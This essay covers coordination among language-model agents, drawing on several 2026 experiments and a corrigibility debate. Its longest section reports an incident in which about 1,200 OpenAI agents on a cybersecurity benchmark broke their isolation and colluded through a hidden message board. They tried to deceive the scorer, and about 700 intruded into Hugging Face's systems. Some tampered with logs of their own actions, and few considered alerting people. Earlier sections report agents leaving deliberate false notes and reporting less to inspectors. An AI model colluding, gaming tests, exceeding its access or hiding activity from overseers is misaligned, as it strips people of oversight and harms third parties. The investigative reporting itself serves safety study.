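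Suppose the agent in the paperclip workshop makes nine copies of itself, so that ten workers can do ten jobs. If each picks a job at random, the chance that nobody picks a particular job is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. On average, three or four jobs go undone while some workers duplicate others' work. Copies that reason identically could do even worse, because they might all pick the same job. *Theory of Scene* (2026), a paper on coordination between language models, calls this the "symmetry trap". Its solution is to give each agent a different public role, which determines the agent's part in a common plan. The group needs some way to assign jobs, even if that only means numbering the workers from one to ten.

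If work passes from one worker to another, the group has a use for shared records as well as assignments. Suppose a spare part is in one of 100 drawers. A worker who remembers which drawers they have opened will find the part after opening 50.5 drawers on average. If a new worker takes over after each drawer, chooses the next at random and leaves no note, the group will need 100 on average because it will reopen empty drawers. A chalk mark on each opened drawer would bring the average back to 50.5.

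Workers can interfere with each other even when their records are accurate. If two copies read that the workshop's battery has enough charge for one job, and both start work, each may use half the charge and neither will finish. The workers need a way to reserve the battery, which amounts to temporary ownership.

Reservations can lead to what programmers call a deadlock. One copy may reserve the press and wait for the battery while another reserves the battery and waits for the press. This can happen even if neither copy is selfish. The group could prevent it with a rule that everyone reserves the battery first, or with a supervisor who can tell one copy to give way. Even copies that agree about the goal may disagree about which plan is best because they have seen different evidence, so they also need a way to settle conflicts.

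The last need comes from mistakes. If ten workers each make one part of a machine, and each part is sound 95% of the time, all ten are sound only 60% of the time. Suppose an inspector catches nine out of ten faulty parts and has them remade correctly. Each part is then sound 99.5% of the time, so the whole machine is sound 95% of the time.

None of these arrangements is a landmark for making paperclips, since one patient agent could do all ten jobs in turn. Even when the work is divided, some are useful but not necessary, because a group without notes will still find the spare part eventually. But going without these arrangements becomes a greater disadvantage as the number of workers grows. Each need can also be met in several ways, so a forecaster can be fairly confident that a large group will have some way of assigning jobs, but not know whether it will be a rota, a boss or a numbering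 scheme.

### What coordination costs

Coordination takes time that the group could spend on the job. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) measured this in groups of up to nine copies of one language model. One copy acted as chief executive and could hire up to eight specialists, who shared a message board and files. The researchers trained all the copies on a single reward for the group's results.

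Suppose keeping in touch with one colleague takes a fraction c of an agent's time. If all n agents talk to one another, each spends c(n − 1) of its time on coordination. If they communicate only through a reporting tree, there are n − 1 links and each link takes up two agents' time, so agents spend an average of 2c(n − 1)/n of their time on coordination.

A chief executive with one specialist spent 12% of working time on coordination, so c is 0.12 in both formulas. For nine agents who all talk to each other, the first formula predicts that coordination would take 96% of their time, leaving almost none for the work. The second formula predicts 21% for nine agents arranged in a tree. The measured figure was 30%, much closer to the prediction for the tree.

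The groups became more organised as training went on. Lead roles rose from about 1% to 11% of hires in software projects, and the share of groups in which one agent reviewed another's work rose from 40% to 67%. At first, 71% of opening plans for building software split the program into components for different agents. By the end, 36% did, and 49% had one agent write most of the code while others tested and reviewed it. The experiment shows how agents learned to use the chief executive, message board and shared files that the designers supplied, but not whether they would have invented them.

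Extra workers brought diminishing returns. According to the researchers' fitted curves, eight specialists wrote about 3.9 times as much code as one on open-ended tasks, but only 1.9 times as much on tasks with a fixed specification. Lines of code are a crude measure of output. On a test of difficult mathematical proofs, the trained model scored 39.0% as a group and 23.8% alone, though much of the average gain across tests came from the extra text the group produced. The same arrangement lowered two other models' scores on 12 of 16 tests each, so a forecaster can't assume that an agent will divide its work just because it can.

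Agents trained on a shared reward still needed enforcement. In a separate game, agents chose how much of their own money to put into a common fund. When they could punish one another, they contributed 94–97% throughout training. Without punishment, contributions peaked at 81%, fell to 31% and recovered to only about half by the end. But enforcement was unnecessary in a fishing game with a stated sustainable quota, where agents took roughly that amount and never reported one another, although they could.

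In another test, a simulated crew of eight had too little air and needed two members to leave. The final version of the model failed in 2 of 30 runs. In those runs, the crew drew lots to choose who would leave, but most of those drawn declined to go. The crew had no way of settling the dispute, and the air ran out.

### The restaurant argument

The AI researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell argued in 2025 that a subgoal comes with restraints that a terminal goal lacks. They imagine somebody whose only terminal goal is to bake a chocolate cake. This baker doesn't mind if the oven melts ten minutes after the cake is done. But if the baker runs out to buy missing cocoa and melts the oven in the process, that is a disaster, because the cake still has to be baked. Buying cocoa is a subgoal, so the baker has to pursue it without spoiling the other things the cake requires.

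A cook has more reason for restraint when the cake is itself a subgoal. A cook who cares only about a restaurant's long-term success doesn't know what customers will order tomorrow, and so avoids wasting ingredients or breaking tools. Other cooks use the kitchen too, so a cook who uses some of the eggs should put the rest back where the others will look for them, or say where they are. Clean plates, counter space and money are useful for almost every dish. A cook whose terminal goal is one cake might seize them all, while a cook who serves the restaurant has reason to keep them available and even to clean a counter for somebody else.

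Wentworth and Lorell then suggest building an AI with no terminal goal. It would pursue its tasks while respecting the restraints common to a wide range of subgoals. They hope such an agent would be corrigible, meaning roughly that it would not resist people's attempts to correct it or shut it down.

Max Harms, who also works on corrigibility, replied that the cooks get along because they all serve the same restaurant. Any two agents who know they share a goal will want to coordinate and make their actions clear to each other, whether or not anyone calls that goal instrumental. Wentworth and Lorell had conceded that the cook might willingly ruin a taxi driver in another city. Harms predicted that an agent without a terminal goal would turn the universe into "batteries/black holes, computers, and robots", and he saw no reason for it to respect agents with other goals.

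On one view, an agent would build infrastructure only as far as the building typically left other subgoals alone, for a wide variety of terminal goals. It might well build on a huge scale, but it would keep out of the way of others' plans and make its batteries and computers easy for them to use. Divided work would then change who can use the infrastructure more than how much of it there is.

Much therefore depends on whose subgoals count. People need breathable air and farmland, but most conceivable goals don't require them, so a restraint that protects only what is useful for most goals might protect neither. Forecasters face the same difficulty when they choose a distribution of goals to measure POWER. Harms came to regard the search for common restraints as a neat idea, but he expected fixed constraints to be either easy to get around or so strict that they paralysed the agent.

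Another commenter pointed out that even colleagues may disrupt one another's work. A head chef may close the restaurant for renovation, which temporarily ruins every other cook's plans but benefits the restaurant. The shared goal gives cooks a reason to preserve one another's tools only while doing so is good for business.

The *Avalon-M1* experiments provide some indirect evidence. During training, the share of groups in which a specialist planned or offered to help a teammate rose from 10% to nearly 60%, but openness towards outsiders did not grow. In a simulated test where agents could take control from a human committee, every early group reported a concern to an independent inspector, but from the middle of training at most 7% of groups contacted either the inspector or the committee. No agent took control, so the agents continued to restrain themselves towards people while telling them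 less. This fits Harms's view that making one's actions visible is mainly for colleagues. In a test about a falsified safety report, however, reporting fell and then recovered. Zarov and colleagues suspect that both declines happened because training never rewarded outside reporting, but they cannot confirm this from their experiments.

### A world with notes

*TerraLingua* (2026), an experiment by Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, placed language-model agents in a simulated world without appointing a leader. Each run began with twenty agents on a 50-by-50 grid, usually with scarce food. The agents used up energy at every step, lived for at most 100 steps, and could give energy away, steal it or use it to produce offspring. They could also leave written notes, which later agents could read and edit. A run lasted up to 3,000 steps, and the researchers ran each of eight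 versions of the world five times.

Afterwards, another AI model read the records and labelled what each group had done. One of its labels was "infrastructure", meaning tools or notes that a group shared.

The agents used notes to meet several of the needs that arise when work is divided. They used one to assign agents to different parts of the map to avoid congestion, and others to list food, mark paths or promise five units of energy to anyone who reported a new source. Late in one run, there was a note ordering everyone to report to a "command hub", and there were rival notes calling for independence. The agents also needed a way to check the notes, since one agent left a false warning that the south had little food, hoping to keep the others out of its way.

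In one version of the world, agents could write notes but not read them. These groups had the least collective memory and division of labour, and agents stole energy far more often. Yet the population lasted 2,251 steps on average, compared with 1,671 in the main version. Shared records helped agents to organise but were not necessary for survival. The researchers think these agents may have lasted longer because they had less to read and think about.

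The number of notes depended heavily on the prompt. The main version ended with a paragraph telling agents that they had no set goal, that they could cooperate or fight, among other things, and that the effects of notes were yet to be discovered. Agents wrote an average of 5.3 notes each with this paragraph and 2.3 without it. When the researchers replaced it with one encouraging creativity, agents wrote 9.6 but neglected to eat, and the population died out after 108 steps on average.

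Agents built on earlier notes whether or not the paragraph was there. The longest chain in a run averaged 175 notes with it and 152 without it. But the AI observer also found chains averaging 51 notes when nobody could read the notes. Some of those links may have come through messages or an agent's own memory, and others may not have been real.

Writing a note usually used no resources, and notes had no physical effects. One agent wrote a note announcing an "Energy Sharing Hub" that would transfer ten units when activated, but the note could not transfer anything. *TerraLingua* is therefore good evidence that language models write about shared infrastructure, but weaker evidence that they would build it if they had to supply the materials.

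### Teams with and without a designer

Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, tested whether agents work better when somebody else organises them. The study covers about 25,000 tasks, eight models and groups of 4 to 256 agents. In a pilot with eight agents, a language model judged the groups' answers on a scale from 0.25 to 1:

| How the agents coordinated | Average score |
|---|---|
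| One agent assigned roles, and the others worked in parallel | 0.640 |
| Agents took turns, saw the finished work so far and chose their own roles | 0.724 |
| Agents announced their intentions, then all made their choices | 0.510 |
| Agents saw only the roles from earlier tasks, and all chose at once | 0.503 |

Agents who all chose their roles at once duplicated one another's, like the ten copies in the workshop. Announcing their intentions first barely helped. Taking turns gave the best results. In a later test with 16 agents, it beat having a coordinator by 12–14% with each of three models.

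The paper's title recommends dropping the hierarchy, but the first two rows differ in two ways. Agents who took turns could choose their roles and see what their predecessors had finished, while those under a coordinator worked in parallel without seeing one another's results. Seeing earlier work could explain some or all of the advantage. Taking turns also gives up the speed that is often the reason for dividing work.

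In a separate comparison with fixed roles, letting agents choose their own roles raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score by 3.5% but lowered GLM-5's by 9.6%. Groups of 256 agents did no better than groups of 64, and about 45% of the agents in the largest groups stayed idle. All the tasks were artificial, and Dochkina acknowledges that AI judges may have biases, such as a preference for long answers.

### Roles that nobody assigned

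In *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?*, El Kandoussi (2026) put seven working language models in a group chat and asked them to plan a food delivery app or a festival. Each model's prompt contained only its own nickname and the nicknames of the others. Two AI judges labelled 13,786 messages from 208 runs across 12 conditions for behaviours such as leading, agreeing and giving technical detail.

The study compares agents by the similarity of their behaviour, where 1 means that two agents showed the behaviours in the same proportions and 0 means that they had none in common:

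| Group | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Different models, neutral nicknames | 0.56 |
| Different models, real model names | 0.77 |
| Eight copies of one model | 0.85 |
| Different models, empty prompt | 0.89 |

Different models therefore took on different roles, but mostly when the prompt gave them some idea of who was present. Eight copies of one model behaved much more alike, though the comparison used only one model, and copies of another might differ more. An agent working alone showed almost none of the behaviours, which El Kandoussi takes as evidence that the group produced them. This result is not very surprising, since an agent by itself has nobody to lead or agree with.

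The group also included a retired model that returned only error messages. In the basic condition, other agents responded to its absence 13 times across 6 of 21 runs. Eight times they only noted that it was missing, and the other five times they took over or redistributed its tasks. El Kandoussi measured the conversation, not the quality of the plans, so we can't tell whether any of this made the groups more effective.

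Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) report stronger specialisation in *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies*. They simulated 18 agents, made up of two families of six plus six unattached agents, over 30 rounds, with five runs in each of two conditions. The agents produced three kinds of goods, which each community pooled and shared out. The specialisation score rose to 0.972 when all agents started with the same balance of skills, and to 0.985 when each group was better at something different.

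That score measures how closely an agent's skills match its own preferences. Eighteen agents who all liked and produced the three goods in equal amounts would score a perfect 1, even though none of them had specialised. The score was also just as high when the researchers removed the modules that let agents judge one another and track their relationships. A high score therefore cannot show that social life produced a division of labour.

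Authority, which Ji and colleagues measured by how often other agents adopted an agent's proposals, depended on those modules. Without them, it fell by 70% in DeepSeek-V3 and by 39% in Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The paper also reports a 70% fall for GPT-4o mini, but the underlying figures match DeepSeek's to the last digit, which may be a copying error. The experiment's design included the families and the pooling of goods, so they are not evidence of what agents would set up by themselves.

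### Which forms recur

Specialisation appears most reliably when the task requires it. *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026) describes seven agents in a game where apples grow only if somebody cleans up. The agents had no role labels, yet three cleaned and ate nothing, three ate nearly 60 apples each, and one hardly moved. In a cooking game where each agent could reach everything it needed, the same training produced no coordination. When the kitchen's layout prevented either agent from delivering a dish alone, the pair learned to work together and delivered between seven and eight dishes on average.

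Several groups of agents also kept shared records. The agents in *TerraLingua* wrote notes under every prompt, the OpenLife agents set up signed records, and about 1,200 agents shared a message board in July 2026. But groups can coordinate in other ways. In *Waggle* (2026), interchangeable agents learned a single local rule and formed and reorganised their coordination by applying it repeatedly, without explicit roles or an overall structure.

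Hierarchy is harder to predict. It grew during training in *Avalon-M1*, which had a chief executive from the start. Dochkina's groups developed at most two levels of hierarchy as they expanded from 4 to 64 agents, and command hubs were rare in *TerraLingua*.

The effect of assigning roles depends most on the prompt and on what is measured. *Beyond Division of Labor* (2026) compared groups of agents solving mathematics problems with and without assigned roles. The share of first rounds in which every agent gave its own final answer was at most 12% with roles and at least 85% without them, partly because the prompt without roles asked each agent for its best answer. Roles greatly changed the agents' behavior but did not improve the group's first answer.

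Masumori and colleagues found that the OpenLife agents grew more distinct over time and took on different social roles. In Dochkina's study, agents that could choose freely hardly ever kept a role from one task to the next, and groups of eight used 5,006 different role names. When agents instead built up records of their skills, they specialised more as the groups grew. A prediction of stable specialists would have been right only for the agents with skill records.

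## How 1,200 agents organised themselves to pass a test

In July 2026 OpenAI gave tens of thousands of its agents a cybersecurity test. It tried to keep them apart, with each on its own computer, but about 1,200 found one another and built an organisation. In most experiments on coordination, researchers put the agents in a group and watch how they work together.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened from the agents' messages and written reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which studies the risks of AI agents, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The incident is a useful test of theory because nobody designed how the agents organised themselves, although OpenAI's training had probably encouraged parts of it.

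### The test and the obstacle

The test was a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each task gives an agent a program with a known security flaw, which the agent must use to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. The agent then submits the flag to show that it succeeded. Each agent had a limited budget, which often lasted for days.

ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible because the flaw does not give access to the flag. They did not intend this, as it can be hard to tell in advance what a flaw will allow. OpenAI's own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), reports that the company's agents rarely gave up even when a task seemed impossible. Like the agents in the simulated offices, they looked for another route when the permitted one was blocked.

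Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board, so each was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a task outside this group. Impossibility may not explain the whole difference, because an agent with a hard task probably also runs longer and has more time to find the board.

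### A request for help

The agents all installed software from the same internal library and could see traces of what others had fetched, so they were not completely separate. One agent, which named itself PHASEONE10841 after its task, discovered that it could leave short notes in the library. Seven hours later it had concluded that its task was impossible, and on the evening of 8 July it posted a request for ideas.

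Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files. Wijk and colleagues sorted these by searching for typical words and formats, so the counts are approximate:

| Kind of entry | Number, 7–13 July |
|---|---|
| Information and ideas | 37,386 |
| Questions and requests | 19,261 |
| Results | 6,716 |
| Files | 5,161 |
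| Coordination, such as claiming a job or asking others to wait | 3,810 |
| Automatic logs | 3,115 |

The agents mostly used the board to share information. Only about one entry in 20 was explicitly about coordination, not counting assignments that agents wrote as replies.

Most agents never found the board. Even if OpenAI launched only 20,000 agents and a third of them had impossible tasks, fewer than one in five of the agents with impossible tasks joined it. But a single agent can start a board that others can find. If each of those roughly 6,700 agents had an independent one in 1,000 chance of starting one, the chance that at least one would is 99.9%.

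Their chances were not really independent, since about 95% of the agents were copies of the same unreleased research model. The rest were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released. Even so, more than one agent had the idea. Other agents had started a different board about five hours earlier, and PHASEONE10841 did not know about it.

### The check that did not exist

Within an hour of the first request, an agent proposed a way to work out the flag for any task without doing it. Another agent, whose task was possible, confirmed that the method worked. Cotra said in *Ajeya Cotra*, a Dwarkesh Podcast interview about the investigation, that this took no more than four hours. OpenAI's scorer checked only whether the flag was correct, so the agents could have passed by submitting it.

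The agents didn't know this. The research paper about ExploitGym had led them to believe that the scorer would also examine a record of their work and fail any agent that had found the flag in the wrong way. Much of their effort on the board over the next few days went into getting past this check. OpenAI calls the result a "failed metagame", because the agents were trying to outwit a scoring system they had misunderstood, and their scores did not improve.

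About 700 agents eventually broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and some agents tampered with the records of their own actions. They did this mostly to learn about the scorer or deceive it. An AI model reviewed the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in during the busiest hour. It labelled 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, 66 as wanting shared infrastructure or login details, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. An agent could have several motives, and Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check the labels in detail.

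The scorer required only the correct flag, so a forecaster who knew exactly how it worked would have expected the agents to finish within hours of finding the method. That prediction would have been wrong because the agents believed they also needed an acceptable record of how they had found the flag. If a task was impossible, no honest record could be acceptable. Getting around the check was therefore a necessary step in the task as the agents understood it, though not in the actual task.

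A forecaster with an incomplete list of actions can overestimate what an agent needs. An agent with a false belief about its goal can make the same mistake, and then build what it thinks it needs. To predict this, a forecaster has to apply the landmark test to the task as the agent understands it. In this case, reading the ExploitGym paper would have helped.

The agents seem to have got their ideas for research from the paper. Cotra thinks that if it had described checks by people, they would probably have launched a similarly ambitious effort to deceive people instead. Nobody has been able to test this, because OpenAI closed off access to the model after the incident.

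### A coordinator and its recruiters

About ten hours after the board began, a new agent arrived with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger remaining budget. PHASEONE10841 gave it a file of notes and let it take over the research. The new agent wrote in its reasoning that there were "too many duplicate efforts" and began to assign work.

This coordinator sent hundreds of assignments, roughly 10% of those on the board while it was active. Its share fell from about 20% on 9 July to 5% on 11 July, as it became less active and other coordinators took on more. Agents often passed on parts of their assignments to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that could be traced back to the coordinator. Because the sample is small, the true share of agents could be from about 15% to 50%.

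The coordinator put agents in charge of particular projects and appointed recruiters, which looked for agents with little budget left and persuaded them to run risky experiments. Other agents built shared tools, such as better internet access and a system that recorded when their computers reset. A reset erased some of an agent's recent memory but not its messages on the board, so some agents seem to have backed up their notes there.

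The agents also developed rules for shared resources. An "owner" was in charge of a resource, and an agent could use HOLD to ask others to leave it alone, VETO to block a plan, or STOP to end an activity.

In one case, a shared file disappeared while its owner was unresponsive. Another agent had a copy but hesitated to restore it, because only the owner was supposed to change the file. The agent looked at how a colleague had handled an earlier emergency, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody objected. The owner later came back and thanked the agent.

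The agents made new rules as new problems came up. When the list of messages became too long to read easily, one agent set up a mailbox and asked others to reply there. Another agent had created a mailbox about five hours earlier, but nobody had used it. Other agents later copied the idea, and mailboxes became common.

On 13 July an agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another. Agents then began adding digital signatures to important messages so that others could check who had written them, as the OpenLife agents had done with their records. By the end of the day, 19 agents had sent 429 signed messages. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

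### Why some agents risked their own tasks

Some experiments could ruin an agent's own attempt at the test. Others revealed something about the scorer only after the agent had submitted its answer and stopped running, so it could not use the result. Several of the board's largest projects relied on agents that volunteered for these experiments anyway.

Whether volunteering makes sense depends on the agent's own chance of passing. Suppose an experiment would end that chance but raise the chances of 300 other agents by one percentage point each. On average, this would produce three more passes among the others. An agent with a 60% chance of passing should volunteer only if it values another agent's pass at more than a fifth of its own. For an agent with a 3% chance, the threshold is a hundredth.

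Many of the volunteers thought they had almost no chance of passing because they had already seen the flag that the board had worked out. They believed the scorer would disqualify them for this even if they later solved the task properly, and they called it being "poisoned". One volunteer worried about wasting its very large remaining budget, but agreed to go ahead after deciding that its own chances might already be close to zero.

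By experimenting, the agents gave up a nearly certain pass, though they thought they had almost nothing to lose. The check did not exist, so an agent that knew its flag could have passed by submitting it.

Recruiters also put pressure on agents. One agent promised to run an experiment, then tried to delay it by two hours. Another agent replied that the first had nothing to lose, that the information would save hundreds of others and that it should keep its word. The first agent admitted it was reluctant to throw away its remaining budget, but decided that fairness required it to go ahead. Wijk and colleagues think it probably ran the experiment, but could not confirm this.

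Agents turned down some risks. The agent that had first proposed one kind of experiment considered running an ambitious version at the end of its attempt. It estimated that the experiment would help in fewer than 5% of cases and might carry a risk of more than 20%, so it declined. Cotra told the Dwarkesh Podcast that agents would accept a loss only if the benefit to the others was large.

The agents' low chance of passing explains why they had little to lose by helping one another, but not why they helped at all. OpenAI had trained its models to work together on some tasks, and believes this habit carried over to situations where they were supposed to work alone. Unauthorised communication became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. Agents may also have treated messages from others as instructions. One paused because it recognised that an action was unauthorised,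 then continued after another agent gave it a six-minute deadline and told it to go ahead.

### Conflicts, wasted work and an early end

Between 8 and 13 July, the agents did not find a general way to get past the scorer's supposed check. Wijk and colleagues believe the agents achieved some things that no single agent could have, however long it ran. But they find it hard to say how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them.

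The rules sometimes broke down. One agent found that someone had changed its files despite a HOLD, and another complained that a colleague had ignored its requests to pause and was blocking the queue. An agent with a risky plan gave everyone about 40 seconds to veto it, then went ahead when nobody replied.

Some of the information agents shared was also wrong. Agents trying to understand the computer resets saw patterns in a handful of cases and announced when the next wave would come. Others hurried an experiment because of one forecast, but the resets did not come when expected.

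The board was more useful when an experiment failed. One agent volunteered to try to cause a reset, announced its plan and never reported back. Within about ten minutes, other agents had concluded that the damage was permanent and warned everybody not to repeat the experiment. Agents working alone might have made the same mistake many times.

We can't tell what the organisation would have achieved with more time. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including the most important coordinators at that point. Wijk and colleagues think that something outside the agents' control probably ended their runs.

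The earlier agents' messages remained on the board. Cotra understands from OpenAI's technical report that later agents found them and, by 19 July, had completed one of the projects the earlier agents had left unfinished. The board therefore preserved knowledge for agents that had never worked with the agents that wrote the messages, as written notes did in *TerraLingua*.

### What the investigators could see

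Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They eventually had about 1,300 records of individual agents' work, many of them millions of tokens long, and a copy of the main message board. During the second visit, they found that their initial set of about 285 records covered only a minority of the relevant activity, and OpenAI then provided a much fuller set. The researchers picked 100 messages at random and could trace 99 of them to an agent in the fuller set that had probably written the message or set up a program to write it.

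Nobody could read this much material in six days, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. It made errors that they did not notice for some time. It was also one of the models involved in the incident, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

The terms of access also limited the investigation. It covered events up to 13 July and left out how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the published report and allowed only 30 direct extracts from the agents' reasoning. The investigators could not question the main model. They also acknowledge that wanting companies to keep inviting outside researchers affected some of their judgements about what to write.

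Cotra has openly acknowledged how wrong her expectations were. She had expected a few agents, perhaps from three different models, to have escaped separately or as part of one group. She thought reports of agents leaving notes might be a misunderstanding, and that the agents had wanted to steal answers. She was also surprised that they were willing to make sacrifices for one another.

The investigators did not know until the third visit whether the agents' talk of holds and vetoes had any practical effect. It could have been what Cotra calls "weird play-acting", like the energy hub in *TerraLingua* that existed only as a note. The investigators became convinced that much of it was real when they traced an assignment from the agent that sent it to the agents that carried it out.

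Platformer quotes the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who wrote that people would have dismissed the story as "too on the nose" if it had been fiction. Evidently, someone can think about such agents for years, recognise the general pattern, and still find the details hard to believe.

### What theory would have predicted

Most of the needs behind the organisation were predictable, but some of the ways in which the agents met them were not.

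| Structure | Predictable beforehand? | What a forecaster would have needed to know |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts to get around the test | Yes | Many tasks were impossible, and the agents seldom gave up |
| A shared record | Yes, but not its location | Agents could write where others could read |
| General tools and access | Yes | Agents had enough time to benefit from them |
| Owners, holds and vetoes | The purpose, but not the exact rules | Many agents would want the same resources |
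| A leading coordinator | Partly | Some agents had much larger budgets than others |
| Research into a nonexistent check | Only with the right information | What the agents would read and believe |
| Recruiters and volunteers | Hardly | Agents cared about one another, and many thought they had already failed |

The board is a side structure that would have been useful for many goals. Cotra says the agents did much of what they did for "instrumental convergence-type reasons". For example, they worked on better internet access because it might help the group, often without a specific plan for using it. This is close to what Omohundro and Bostrom predicted about resources.

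Self-preservation is less straightforward. Since survival is only a means to the goal, an agent with no chance of passing has no reason to protect its own attempt. But if it cares only about its own score, it has no reason to help others either. A forecaster would have needed evidence about how these particular agents treated their peers.

The agents shared their discoveries freely with one another, but Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person to what was happening, and none of those agents did. Some agents refused to take part, and others objected to particular plans. When one asked whether it could email a researcher for access to some data, another vetoed the idea as manipulative, and the first agent obeyed.

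Anyone with access to OpenAI's records could have predicted the board without any theory, because its agents had already built one. In May, an agent in training left a note in the software library asking others for a missing file. By late that month, an internal team had seen agents exchanging messages. In early July, heavy use by agents caused the library to fail. OpenAI erased the messages when it rebuilt the library, but the people in charge of the response did not know how much the agents had been communicating. After OpenAI resumed its tests on 7 July, agents took about a day to start communicating again.

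collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, published in September 2026, describes a similar case, in which agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's left about 18,000 posts on a small German wiki. They were working on web research tasks and used the wiki to share answers. The investigators believe this was a separate group. If so, neither ExploitGym nor its scoring rules can explain why it formed.

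Researchers have also begun to study this behaviour in controlled conditions. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) reports that language-model agents can coordinate through a shared store without instructions to collaborate or any indication that others can use it. It connects this behaviour with how termites build nests, each responding to traces left by others. The paper is a better guide to July's events than studies in which researchers assign agents to a team.

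However, agents with a shared place to write may still not get useful help. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), agents started coordinating on a message board after a single line in a configuration file mentioned it. But none of the 233 agents that held a key opened the board, so no agent shared a key. Perhaps agents that already have what they need see little reason to look for others. If so, forecasters should expect such boards to attract mainly agents that are stuck, as the July board did.
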